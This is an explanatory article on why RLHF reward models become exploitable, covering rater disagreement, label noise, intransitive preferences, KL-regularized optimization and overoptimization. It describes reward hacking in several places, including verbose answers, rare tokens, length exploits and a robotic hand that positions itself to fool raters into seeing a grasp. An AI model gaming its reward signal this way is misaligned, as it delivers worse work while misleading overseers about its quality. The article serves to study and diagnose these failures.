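# Human label inconsistency and generalization error as sources of exploitable reward models

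## What is a reward model, and when is it exploitable or incoherent?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number estimating how good people would judge the response to be. Developers train it on many thousands of comparisons in which a rater picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. They then use its scores to train another system, usually a chatbot, to produce responses that score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is useful because nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful or honest answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

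A reward model's score is only an estimate, and a system trained to raise it will often find responses where the estimate is too high. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two examples: verbose, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, and repeated rare tokens (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write) that raise the score. Lambert calls it an open research question which errors in the process cause such failures. The raters' comparisons may have been careless, contradictory, biased or open to manipulation. Or the comparisons may have been sound, but the reward model generalized badly from them to responses unlike any in its training data.

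### From comparisons to scores

Each training example consists of a prompt, the response the rater chose and the response the rater rejected. Raters find comparing responses easier than scoring them. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident that it is better than the alternative. If every rejected response is obviously bad, the network learns only coarse distinctions, and if the two responses are nearly alike, the labels become noisy and expensive.

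To turn choices into scores, developers nearly always assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores r(A) and r(B):

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each is chosen half the time. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being chosen, a difference of 2 gives it 88%, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Under the model, raters therefore pick the lower-scoring response 27% of the time when the scores differ by 1, so a single such choice is no evidence that the scores are wrong.

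Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the rater's choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. The gradient with respect to each score is almost three times as large in the second case (0.73 against 0.27).

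The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no probability, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. A more serious problem is that the labels constrain the scores only through the pairs that raters saw. Zhao describes a rater choosing between two answers to a medical question, one cautious and the other shorter but missing a critical caveat. The rater picks the cautious answer. We can't tell from this choice how much the caution counted, how much the rater values brevity, or how the same rater would compare two longer answers. Many different reward models can fit the same labels equally well but score other responses differently, which is called underspecification.

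### From scores to behaviour

The policy is the system that writes the responses. The simplest way to optimize it against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the policy's weights. It draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. Drawing more responses raises the expected score and moves the output further from what the policy would normally write.

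The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response one takes the logarithm of how much more likely the optimized system is to produce it than the original was, and then averages over the optimized system's own responses. For best-of-n the standard formula, with natural logarithms, is

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives a divergence of 0.64 for n = 4 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Even n = 60,000 gives only about 10, so the output shifts slowly as more samples are drawn. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which papers had quoted as exact for years, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a system that outputs 0 or 1 with equal chance, where 1 scores higher. Selection can at most make it output 1 every time, so the true divergence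 never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws, as is normal for long free-form answers.

The other common method, reinforcement learning, changes the policy's weights. Left alone it would chase the score wherever that led, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, usually the system as it stood before this stage. The quantity to maximize is the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference, where β sets the price of drift. This problem has an exact solution:

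$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here π\*(y) is the probability that the optimized policy gives to response y, and π with the subscript "ref" is the reference policy's probability. The optimized policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. One extra point of score multiplies a response's odds against a rival by 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. The same exponential amplifies errors in the score, so at β = 0.1 a response that the reward model overrates by half a point becomes about 150 times more likely, relative to its rivals, than it should be. Real training only approximates this solution, because nobody can list every possible response, but the formula shows why small scoring errors can have large effects on behaviour.

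Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. Zhao derives it from the same Bradley–Terry formula and KL penalty, and warns that it can overoptimize too.

### What makes a reward model exploitable

A reward model is exploitable if optimization can find responses that score higher but are worse by the standard its designers wanted it to learn. An inaccurate reward model is not necessarily exploitable. Underrating some good answers lowers the quality of the policy's responses, but it does not create falsely high scores for the policy to optimize toward. An overrated response does not matter if the policy has practically no chance of producing it. Exploitability therefore depends on how hard one optimizes, and a reward model that is not exploitable under best-of-16 sampling may become exploitable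 during a long run of reinforcement learning.

True quality typically improves at first, because higher scores mostly go with better responses, and then declines while the score keeps climbing. That later stage is called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a synthetic experiment in which a large reward model stood in for the human raters. Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a system does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy really has become better at earning the score, but the score no longer tracks what people wanted.

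### In what sense can a reward model be incoherent?

People's preferences are coherent here if they contain no cycles and if the same content gets the same verdict however it is presented. An ordinary reward model always meets the first requirement because it gives each response a single number, so if r(A) is greater than r(B) and r(B) is greater than r(C), then r(A) is greater than r(C). This is also true of more elaborate designs. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), a study of intransitive preferences, notes that reward models that score several qualities separately and then combine the scores still rank by one number.

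No set of scores can fit human preferences that cycle, but the Bradley–Terry model requires much more than the absence of cycles. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each score difference is about 1, so the difference between A and C is about 2 and A must beat C 88% of the time. Ten responses form 45 pairs, each with its own probability, and the model must reproduce all 45 probabilities from nine free numbers. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes this as trading expressive power for economy.

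Freedom from cycles holds only over fixed strings of text, however, and two strings with the same content can get different scores. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by altering the prompt and both responses in pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. It used 28 alterations that should leave the ranking unchanged, such as paraphrasing the text, adding typing errors and putting spaces around punctuation. In the mathematics pairs, the correct answer was always in a LaTeX box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats could lower accuracy from above 95% to 73%, which suggests that part of the high accuracy had come from recognizing the box.

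A reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way chose the better response in 93.6% of the original chat pairs and 78.3% of the altered ones. On reasoning pairs, its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 65.9%. Those averages include some adversarial changes, such as writing "# bad" after each line of correct code, so it is debatable how well they measure incoherence. Plain paraphrasing is the fairer test, and it lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points on both chat and reasoning and by nearly 12 on safety.

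Rewording the task can have the same effect as rewording the answer. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests reward models that rate a robot's progress toward a stated goal on a scale of 1 to 5, based on its movements. The benchmark states the goal in several equivalent ways and counts a contradiction when the same movements get a 1 or 2 under one phrasing and a 4 or 5 under another.

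Preference cycles can reappear when a reward model's scores depend on wording. Suppose response A scores above response B in one wording and below it in another. The three strings form no cycle, but judged by content, A is both better and worse than B. A policy optimized against this reward model can raise its score by changing only its phrasing.

A reward model can also be coherent but wrong. Suppose raters tend to favor familiar formats or concise answers when they are not paying full attention. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry scores can represent such a habit perfectly. The resulting scores rank the worse response above the better one whenever the habit influences the rater more than the difference in quality that the rater noticed. A consistency check will not catch this error because the scores do not contradict each other.

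### Models that compare pairs, and the money pump

Some preference models take two responses at once and output a preference between them, which allows true cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested one of these, the general preference model, on cyclic data. It represents each response as a list of numbers, which in the simplest version is a point on a circle. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the score of one response against another is then the sine of the angle between them. If A, B and C are evenly spaced around the circle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.87. Under the logistic formula, without rescaling, that is a 70% chance of winning each time.

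Such models allow cycles by design, so that they can represent human preferences that are cyclic. In other systems, cycles are unintended. Wu and colleagues also tested a now-common kind of reward model, in which a language model reads both responses and names the better one. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models used this way are consistent. For each instruction, the judge compared every pair of answers from three chatbots, in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo gave intransitive verdicts on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three chatbots were close in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%. Part of the cause was position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of its place in the prompt, so that the same pair can get different verdicts in different orders. Both judges date from 2023, and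 the gap between them suggests that stronger judges produce fewer cycles.

Philosophers have long used the money pump to show why cyclic preferences are dangerous. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a version in which a dean has three contracts for a job candidate: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, since each step up in rank costs only $500 in salary, but prefers assistant to full because the $1,000 pay gap outweighs the difference in rank. Starting with the full professorship, the candidate pays $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 more to swap that for the associate post, and another $20 to get the full professorship back. The candidate now holds the original contract but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

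The same thing can happen to a program that improves a draft by keeping any revision that a pairwise model ranks above the current version. If the model's preferences cycle, the program can go from A to C, from C to B, and from B to a copy of A with a small flaw added. The model still ranks the flawed copy above B if the flaw is too small to erase A's lead over B. The program then ends with a worse draft than it started with, even though the model ranked each revision above the previous one. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a sequence of offers that exploits even an agent who plans ahead, which answers a standard objection that anyone who foresaw all the offers would stop trading in time. The simpler cycle is enough to exploit the drafting program, because the program compares only two drafts at a time and doesn't plan ahead.

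### Two gaps between what people want and what the model learns

Before the policy is optimized, raters express their preferences as labels, and a reward model is trained on those labels to score responses. Label error is the difference between the comparison a rater gives and the preference the rater is supposed to express. Generalization error is the difference between the model's scores on responses outside the training data and the preferences behind the labels.

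Gao and colleagues describe both gaps in the limitations section of their paper. They write that overoptimization can come from the gap between the reward model and its labels, and separately from the gap between the labels and what people actually intend. The second gap ranges from raters choosing options that only appear to match their intent to much harder philosophical problems about what a person's intent is. Their experiment measures only the first gap. It defined the scorer that supplied the labels as the truth, so no label could be wrong. Much of what the field knows about overoptimization comes from experiments of this design, which cannot show how much human error adds.

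*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly separates problems with human feedback from problems with the reward model, and holds that reward models can generalize badly "even from correctly-labeled training data". Optimization makes this worse because, as Zhao explains, the comparisons come from one distribution of responses and the policy moves to another as it trains, so the scores matter most where labels are scarcest. For AI systems in general, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish specification gaming, where the designers' instructions were flawed, from goal misgeneralization, where a system learns the wrong goal although the instructions were correct.

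### A test for where an exploit comes from

One way to find the source of a particular exploit is to replace every mistaken label with the right one, then train and optimize again with the same prompts, responses, network and training method. If the exploit disappears, it came from the label errors; otherwise, it came from the model's generalization error.

In a well-known robotics example, the reward model inherited its error from human labels. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes raters who watched flat images of a robotic hand learning to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself in their line of sight to the object, because from that angle they could not distinguish this from a real grasp. If the raters had correctly labeled those attempts as failures, the trick would very probably have stopped earning reward.

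Gao and colleagues describe the opposite hypothetical case, in which the labels are correct but the reward model is still exploitable. Suppose the longer answers in the training data are always better, and the raters label them that way. The reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the policy then writes answers much longer than is helpful. This exploit comes from the reward model's generalization error.

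Some exploits need both causes. For example, raters might lean slightly too far toward long answers on pairs where no answer exceeds 300 words, and the network might extend that preference to 3,000-word answers, which the same raters would have hated. Correct labels would remove the exploit, so it counts as inherited under the test, but a network that generalized better would also remove it. Estimating each cause's share by removing that cause and counting the exploits that disappear would count such cases twice, so the shares can add up to more than the whole. Conversely, if correct labels would still have favoured length, the exploit survives the correction and counts as produced, even though the raters' bias made it worse. It therefore helps to measure how far true quality falls, as well as whether the exploit appears.

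The relabelling test also requires knowing the correct labels. In a synthetic experiment, these come from the gold reward, the scorer that stands in for the true preferences. With human raters there may be no agreed standard, and any estimate of the correct labels has errors of its own. *Outer vs inner misalignment* describes an older approach, which classifies failures by whether the primary cause was incorrect training rewards or the learning method's own tendencies. The primary cause is hard to identify when both contributed, whereas the relabelling test at least specifies an experiment.

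Whether an exploit comes from label error or generalization error is a separate question from whether to fix the data or the training. In the hypothetical case about length, the most direct repair is to collect comparisons between very long answers and moderately long ones, which works even though no existing label was wrong. Developers already do something similar when they gather fresh comparisons on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model. So even a company that traced all its exploits to generalization error could have good reason to pay raters for more comparisons. Conversely, a training method that allows for a certain share of mistaken labels can reduce the damage from label error without any relabelling.

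## How inconsistent are the human comparisons that reward models learn from?

Papers on reward models tend to use the word "noise" for conflicting labels on the same pair of responses. These conflicts can arise in at least four ways. A rater may misread an answer or click the wrong button, which is the only one of the four that is plainly a label error. A rater may read both answers properly but choose differently on another day or when the prompt is reworded. Two raters may want different things from an answer. Finally, one person's preferences may be circular, so that no ranking fits them.

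Each kind of inconsistency needs its own measurement. Slips show up on questions with an obvious answer, such as whether two identical responses are alike. Testing whether a rater's verdicts are stable requires showing the same rater the same pair again after a delay, or an equivalent pair worded differently. Measuring disagreement between people requires many raters per pair. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs, enough to tell a pair that divides people evenly from one where somebody slipped. Finding a cycle requires one person to judge all three pairings of A, B and C many times. Few preference datasets allow any of this. The same person rarely rates the same output twice, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

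### How often do raters agree?

In early work on reward models, two people comparing the same two responses typically agreed 60% to 75% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports 73% agreement among researchers and 77% between researchers and hired labelers, excluding pairs where someone was indifferent. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports 73% agreement among the labelers who supplied its training data and 77% among a second group who had not taken a screening test.

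In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic researchers agreed only about 63% of the time with the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF, a public dataset of roughly 160,000 comparisons. They had vetted the workers by spot-checking their writing, not their choices, and did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred responses with broken web links.

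Raw agreement rates from different papers are hard to compare because the chance of agreeing by luck depends on the number of options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found 38% and 44% agreement between an author and a labeler, but their labelers chose the best of several texts. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) allowed ties, which lowers chance agreement from 50% to 33%. Their human judges agreed with GPT-4 60% of the time and with one another about as often. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found 63% agreement and *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) found 69% to 70%, both with an "equal" option. *TaP* (2025) found nearly 80% with ties allowed.

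The disagreement rate overstates how often each rater is wrong. Suppose every pair has a right answer and two raters miss it independently, each with probability e. They then agree with probability

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Agreement of 73% implies that each rater errs about 16% of the time, and agreement of 63% implies about 25%, assuming that errors are spread evenly across comparisons. In practice, error rates vary with difficulty. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% after they discussed the comparisons, which suggests that they had mostly overlooked things rather than wanted different summaries, although colleagues who talk also defer to one another.

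Stable differences in taste are harder to isolate. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. The gap is small, so the groups had similar tastes on average, but individuals within a group could still differ, because such differences would lower both figures. Raters may also understand the task differently, and so disagree with each other even if each would give the same answers on a retest. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

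Averaging over raters removes much of the random variation in their labels. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, taking the most common label from three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and estimated the pooled preferences from each half. The two estimates were almost the same, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975. Averaging does not remove mistakes that raters share, such as favouring answers that agree with the user.

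### How stable is one rater?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one of the few direct retests of people's preferences between chatbot answers. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Because the questions were their own, they were as well placed as anyone to choose the right label. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

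They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called one answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. With samples this small, the 15-point gap could easily be due to chance. Some of the 24 mismatches may also be changes to "about the same", which was an option on the scale, rather than reversals.

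The Bradley–Terry model predicts repeat rates of about this size. If two responses differ in score by 1, two independent choices by the same person should match 61% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 79% of the time. Under this model, people with weak preferences normally change their answers, and the reward model can learn how weak a preference is from how often each response is chosen.

Developers often discard labels that express only a weak preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the 291 clear preferences among its 673 judgements that favoured one side, and Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison at the weakest strength on their scale. The remaining labels are probably more repeatable, but the reward model is trained on fewer examples of responses that people find nearly equal.

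People are much more consistent when they repeat some other kinds of judgement. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again with the order reversed. Every repeat rating fell within one point of the original, whereas two different annotators came that close in only 78% to 84% of cases. Similarity is probably easier to judge than preference, and one point out of five is a loose standard. Still, the study measured consistency within and between people on the same task, so it could show that most of the larger discrepancies came from differences between annotators.

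### Do raters have the preferences they report?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels express no preference. They start from the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people who answered the same survey question about politics months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. These people seemed to answer without having an opinion. The literature calls such answers non-attitudes, and they contain nothing for a reward model to learn. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that constructed preferences, which a rater assembles on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, can be useful. A rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and training on it is defensible.

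Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets in which the same people had judged similar items. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Both use ratings out of 100, so a score can change without changing any ranking. They counted two ratings by one person as inconsistent if the prompts were similar and the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

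The inconsistency rate for PRISM is hard to interpret. The main analysis finds 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%), but a robustness check at the same similarity threshold finds 24,138 out of 43,933 (55%). The higher rate is almost the same for identical prompts as for loosely similar ones, which is odd if unstable judgement is the cause. More likely, the search matched prompts and ignored replies. Of the 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies, and two different replies to the same prompt may deserve different scores.

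That leaves 44 clean cases, in which one person gave different scores to the same reply from the same model. When a model answered "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", one rater scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as inattention or confusion about the task, and 1 as a real but unsettled preference. They looked only at cases that had already failed the 15-point test, so their results show that large swings happen but not how often. The classification is also partly circular, because generic content counted towards classifying a case as a non-attitude, and all 18 generic cases were classified that way.

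PluriHarms allows a better test of wording, though on very few prompts. In three pairs of prompts, the same request was worded differently. Raters' two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse, but 7.9% of the ratings scored the other prompt as worse by more than 15 points.

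The effect of these swings on a reward model depends on whether they cancel out across raters. On two prompts about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of raters changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the average ratings were 48 and 49. On the reactor prompts, 24% changed their rating by that much, and the average fell from 80 to 65. The app prompts produced something close to random label noise, while the reactor prompts produced a systematic shift that adding more raters would not remove. That shift is an error only if the two reactor prompts are equally harmful, a judgment made by one researcher.

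Ghafouri and colleagues also measured each rater's inconsistency by dividing the variance of the rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance in random sets of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of raters, those below the median ratio, judged prompts 13 points more harmful on average. They report that excluding inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, 17 prompts flip when simulated panels of five are drawn only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 flip when panels are drawn only from the other half.

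The ratio is a poor substitute for a retest, however, because it treats all prompts on a theme as if they deserved the same score. A rater who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones therefore looks inconsistent. There is also no evidence that the more consistent raters were more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

They also found that raters' demographics, politics and personality explained almost none of the variation in consistency, and that the theme mattered more than the rater. Stiennon and colleagues had likewise found that leaving out workers with poor agreement did not help. Developers therefore can't expect to fix the problem by dismissing a few bad raters. They could at least measure inconsistency cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

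### What do estimated noise rates measure?

Other researchers estimate the share of bad labels without asking anyone to label the data again. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a program called Cleanlab on five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
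| HelpSteer | Humans | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | Humans | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Cleanlab uses a classifier trained on part of the data to predict the labels of the rest, rotating the parts so that every example gets a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. For each label, it then averages the classifier's confidence in that label over the examples that carry it. It flags an example when the classifier predicts a different label with at least the average confidence for that predicted label.

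A flag means that a classifier disagreed with a label, and the classifier may be wrong. Even a perfect classifier would flag many honest labels, because people often choose the slightly worse of two similar responses. A classifier trained on biased labels also learns the bias, so a dataset can have few flags even when its raters all make the same mistake. Low flag rates are especially hard to trust for machine labels. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the human rate, but they may have been making the same errors.

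The HH-RLHF figure has another problem. Its 321,600 samples are about twice the number of comparisons that Bai and colleagues list, so Pan and colleagues seem to have treated each response as a separate sample, labeled good if it won its comparison and bad if it lost. A poor response can beat a worse one, so a classifier that isn't given the losing response may label the winner bad even though the rater chose correctly. HelpSteer doesn't have this problem because its raters scored responses one at a time.

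Agreement data also suggest that fewer than 39% of comparisons are mistaken. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers and researchers agreed on about 63% of some 320 comparisons. If crowdworkers chose wrongly 39% of the time, independently of the researchers, the two groups would agree on at most 61% of pairs, even if the researchers never erred. If the researchers erred 16% of the time, agreement would be below 58%.

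The accuracy of their reward models also suggests that most of the inconsistency in the helpfulness comparisons lies in close calls. When they trained a model on those comparisons alone, its accuracy rose with the difference in scores almost exactly as the logistic formula predicts. If 39% of the labels had been flipped at random, accuracy would have levelled off at 61% however large the difference.

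### Can one person's preferences form a cycle?

The psychologist Amos Tversky reported in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) that some people's preferences cycle. He offered students pairs of gambles from a series in which each gamble had a slightly smaller prize and a slightly higher chance of winning than the one before. When choosing between neighbouring gambles, they tended to ignore the small difference in odds and take the bigger prize. When choosing between the first and last gambles, they took the likelier win because the odds differed too much to ignore.

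Tversky repeated each pair many times because a single cycle is weak evidence. The three pairwise choices among three options can come out in eight ways, and *Measurements of Rationality* lists the six that fit a ranking. The other two are cycles, so a person who answers at random will produce one a quarter of the time. A person who has a firm ranking but slips on 20% of choices will still produce one 16% of the time.

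Tversky's standard was weak stochastic transitivity: if someone chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then they should choose A over C at least half the time. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that most apparent violations are variation around transitive preferences. In their model a person's ranking may change from moment to moment but never contains a cycle. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* gives the resulting test, which is exact for up to five options:

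$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \leq 1$$

If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter and implies a rate of almost 99%.

*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* notes that passing either test does not guarantee passing the other. A rater might hold each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time. They would then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. The rater's preferences are never cyclic at any one moment, but the accumulated labels are. Pooling labels from three people who each hold one of these rankings has the same effect.

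The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected in 2011 that overall choice frequencies can hide real cycles. Someone who alternated between a cycle and its reverse would choose each option half the time and pass the test. Later work has still tended to find unstable preferences more often than cyclic ones. A commentary by Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticized the brain-imaging study *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* for identifying intransitive people with an index that wasn't based on a model of choice, and reclassified its participants using the two tests above. In the study of frontal damage, patients compared every pair from a set of five items 15 times, and their choices were erratic but transitive. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* calls violations of transitivity relatively scarce, citing Regenwetter and colleagues, but warns that mixing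 different motives in one test can produce them.

These experiments depend on repeating every pair many times, which preference datasets seldom do. Some datasets also rule out cycles by design. Ouyang and colleagues had each labeler rank four to nine responses to a prompt, then converted each ranking into up to 36 comparisons. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so a labeler with cyclic preferences had to break the cycle somewhere, and the data don't show where.

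## Does random label noise make a reward model exploitable?

Suppose that a random share e of all labels comes out reversed, whatever the responses contain. Researchers often add flips of this kind to clean data to imitate careless raters. If people prefer response A to response B with probability p, the labels now favour A with probability

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

At e = 0.25, a 90% preference becomes 70%, a 60% preference becomes 55%, and an even split stays even. As long as e is below one half, most labels on each pair still go to the response that people prefer.

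### Why flips can leave the ranking intact

The effect on a reward model is easiest to work out in an ideal case. Suppose there are n responses to a prompt, raters compare every pair equally often, the supply of labels is unlimited, and the network can give each response any score. Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, and at the minimum the derivative with respect to every score is zero. For each response i, this gives

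$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} q_{ij}$$

Here σ is the logistic function and qᵢⱼ is the share of labels that favour i over j. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for response i if it is compared once with every other response, and the right side is the number the labels give it.

A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, because it has a better chance against each shared opponent and a better than even chance against any lower-scoring response. The scores therefore rank the responses by their total wins. Flips change each total W to (1 − 2e)W + e(n − 1), which preserves the order of the totals and therefore the ranking. This holds even if people's preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model.

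Random flips do change the margins between scores. If three responses have true scores of 4, 2 and 0, the best-fitting scores after 25% flips are about 1.26, 0.63 and 0. These scores no longer fit the labels exactly, because flips stop any response from winning more than 75% of its labels, and the Bradley–Terry model has no such ceiling. The labels favour the top response over the middle one 69% of the time and over the bottom one 74% of the time, while the fitted scores imply 65% and 78%.

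In this ideal case, random flips create no new exploits. Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking, so it picks the same response as before. Reinforcement learning produces a policy that drifts less, because dividing every score by three has the same effect on the optimized policy as tripling β, the weight of the penalty on drift.

### What breaks the guarantee

If pairs are not sampled equally, uniform noise can reverse a ranking even with unlimited data. Suppose the true scores are 4 for A, 3 for B, 1.5 for D and 0 for C, and raters compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. With unlimited correct labels, training recovers these scores exactly. With 25% flips, the difference between A and C falls from 4 to 1.05, because the flips cap A's win rate at 75%. The differences between B and D and between D and C each fall from 1.5 to 0.66, which puts B 1.32 above C. B now outscores A, although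 people prefer A to B 73% of the time. Real datasets often have only one or a few pairs per prompt, so a reward model compares most responses indirectly, through features they share with responses in the data.

With limited data, flips also make every estimate less certain. If each label is flipped with probability e, the gap between the share of labels favoring a response and 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e. Detecting the same preference with equal confidence then requires about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is 4 times as many at 25% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

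If each pair has only one label, no other label on that pair can outvote a flipped one. A large network can memorize the flipped label, and it may then overrate the losing response and others like it. Although the label noise was random, the resulting error is fixed, because a trained reward model gives the same response the same score every time. An optimizer that searches for high scores will tend to find these overrated responses. If 1,000 responses are equally good and the errors in their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest-scoring response will be overrated by about 1.6 on average.

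Overrating alone does not cause overoptimization, in which true quality falls. If quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed, picking the highest-scoring response still improves quality on average, but more slowly than with a perfect scorer. For quality to fall, the most overrated responses have to be bad ones. This could happen if the network makes larger errors on responses unlike its training data, and those responses also tend to be worse.

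Flip rates that vary with the content can reverse rankings even when raters compare every pair equally often. Suppose A wins 90% of its comparisons against a large field of other responses and B wins 70%, but A is long and technical, so raters get 40% of its comparisons backwards and only 5% of B's. A's win rate drops to 58% and B's to 68%, so B gets the higher score. The raters in this example are worse at judging technical answers but not biased against them.

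### Accuracy survives a lot of noise

Most early tests of label noise measured whether the reward model still picks the better response in pairs it has not seen. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on each. With 30% of labels flipped, 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 88% of their peak accuracy. The worst result was 79%, for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF.

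Reporting accuracy as a percentage of its peak makes the weak results look better than they are. If a model's peak accuracy was 65%, random guessing, which is right 50% of the time, would still reach 77% of that peak. The datasets may also have contained errors before any labels were flipped. Still, accuracy generally held up until 30% to 40% of labels were wrong.

The models became less confident as Shen and colleagues flipped more labels. The predicted probability that the better response would win moved towards 50%, much as expected from the derivation. On UltraFeedback, 30% noise roughly halved the calibration error, from 0.183 to 0.086. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and its actual success rate. The models trained on the original labels had been overconfident, and the flips partly corrected this.

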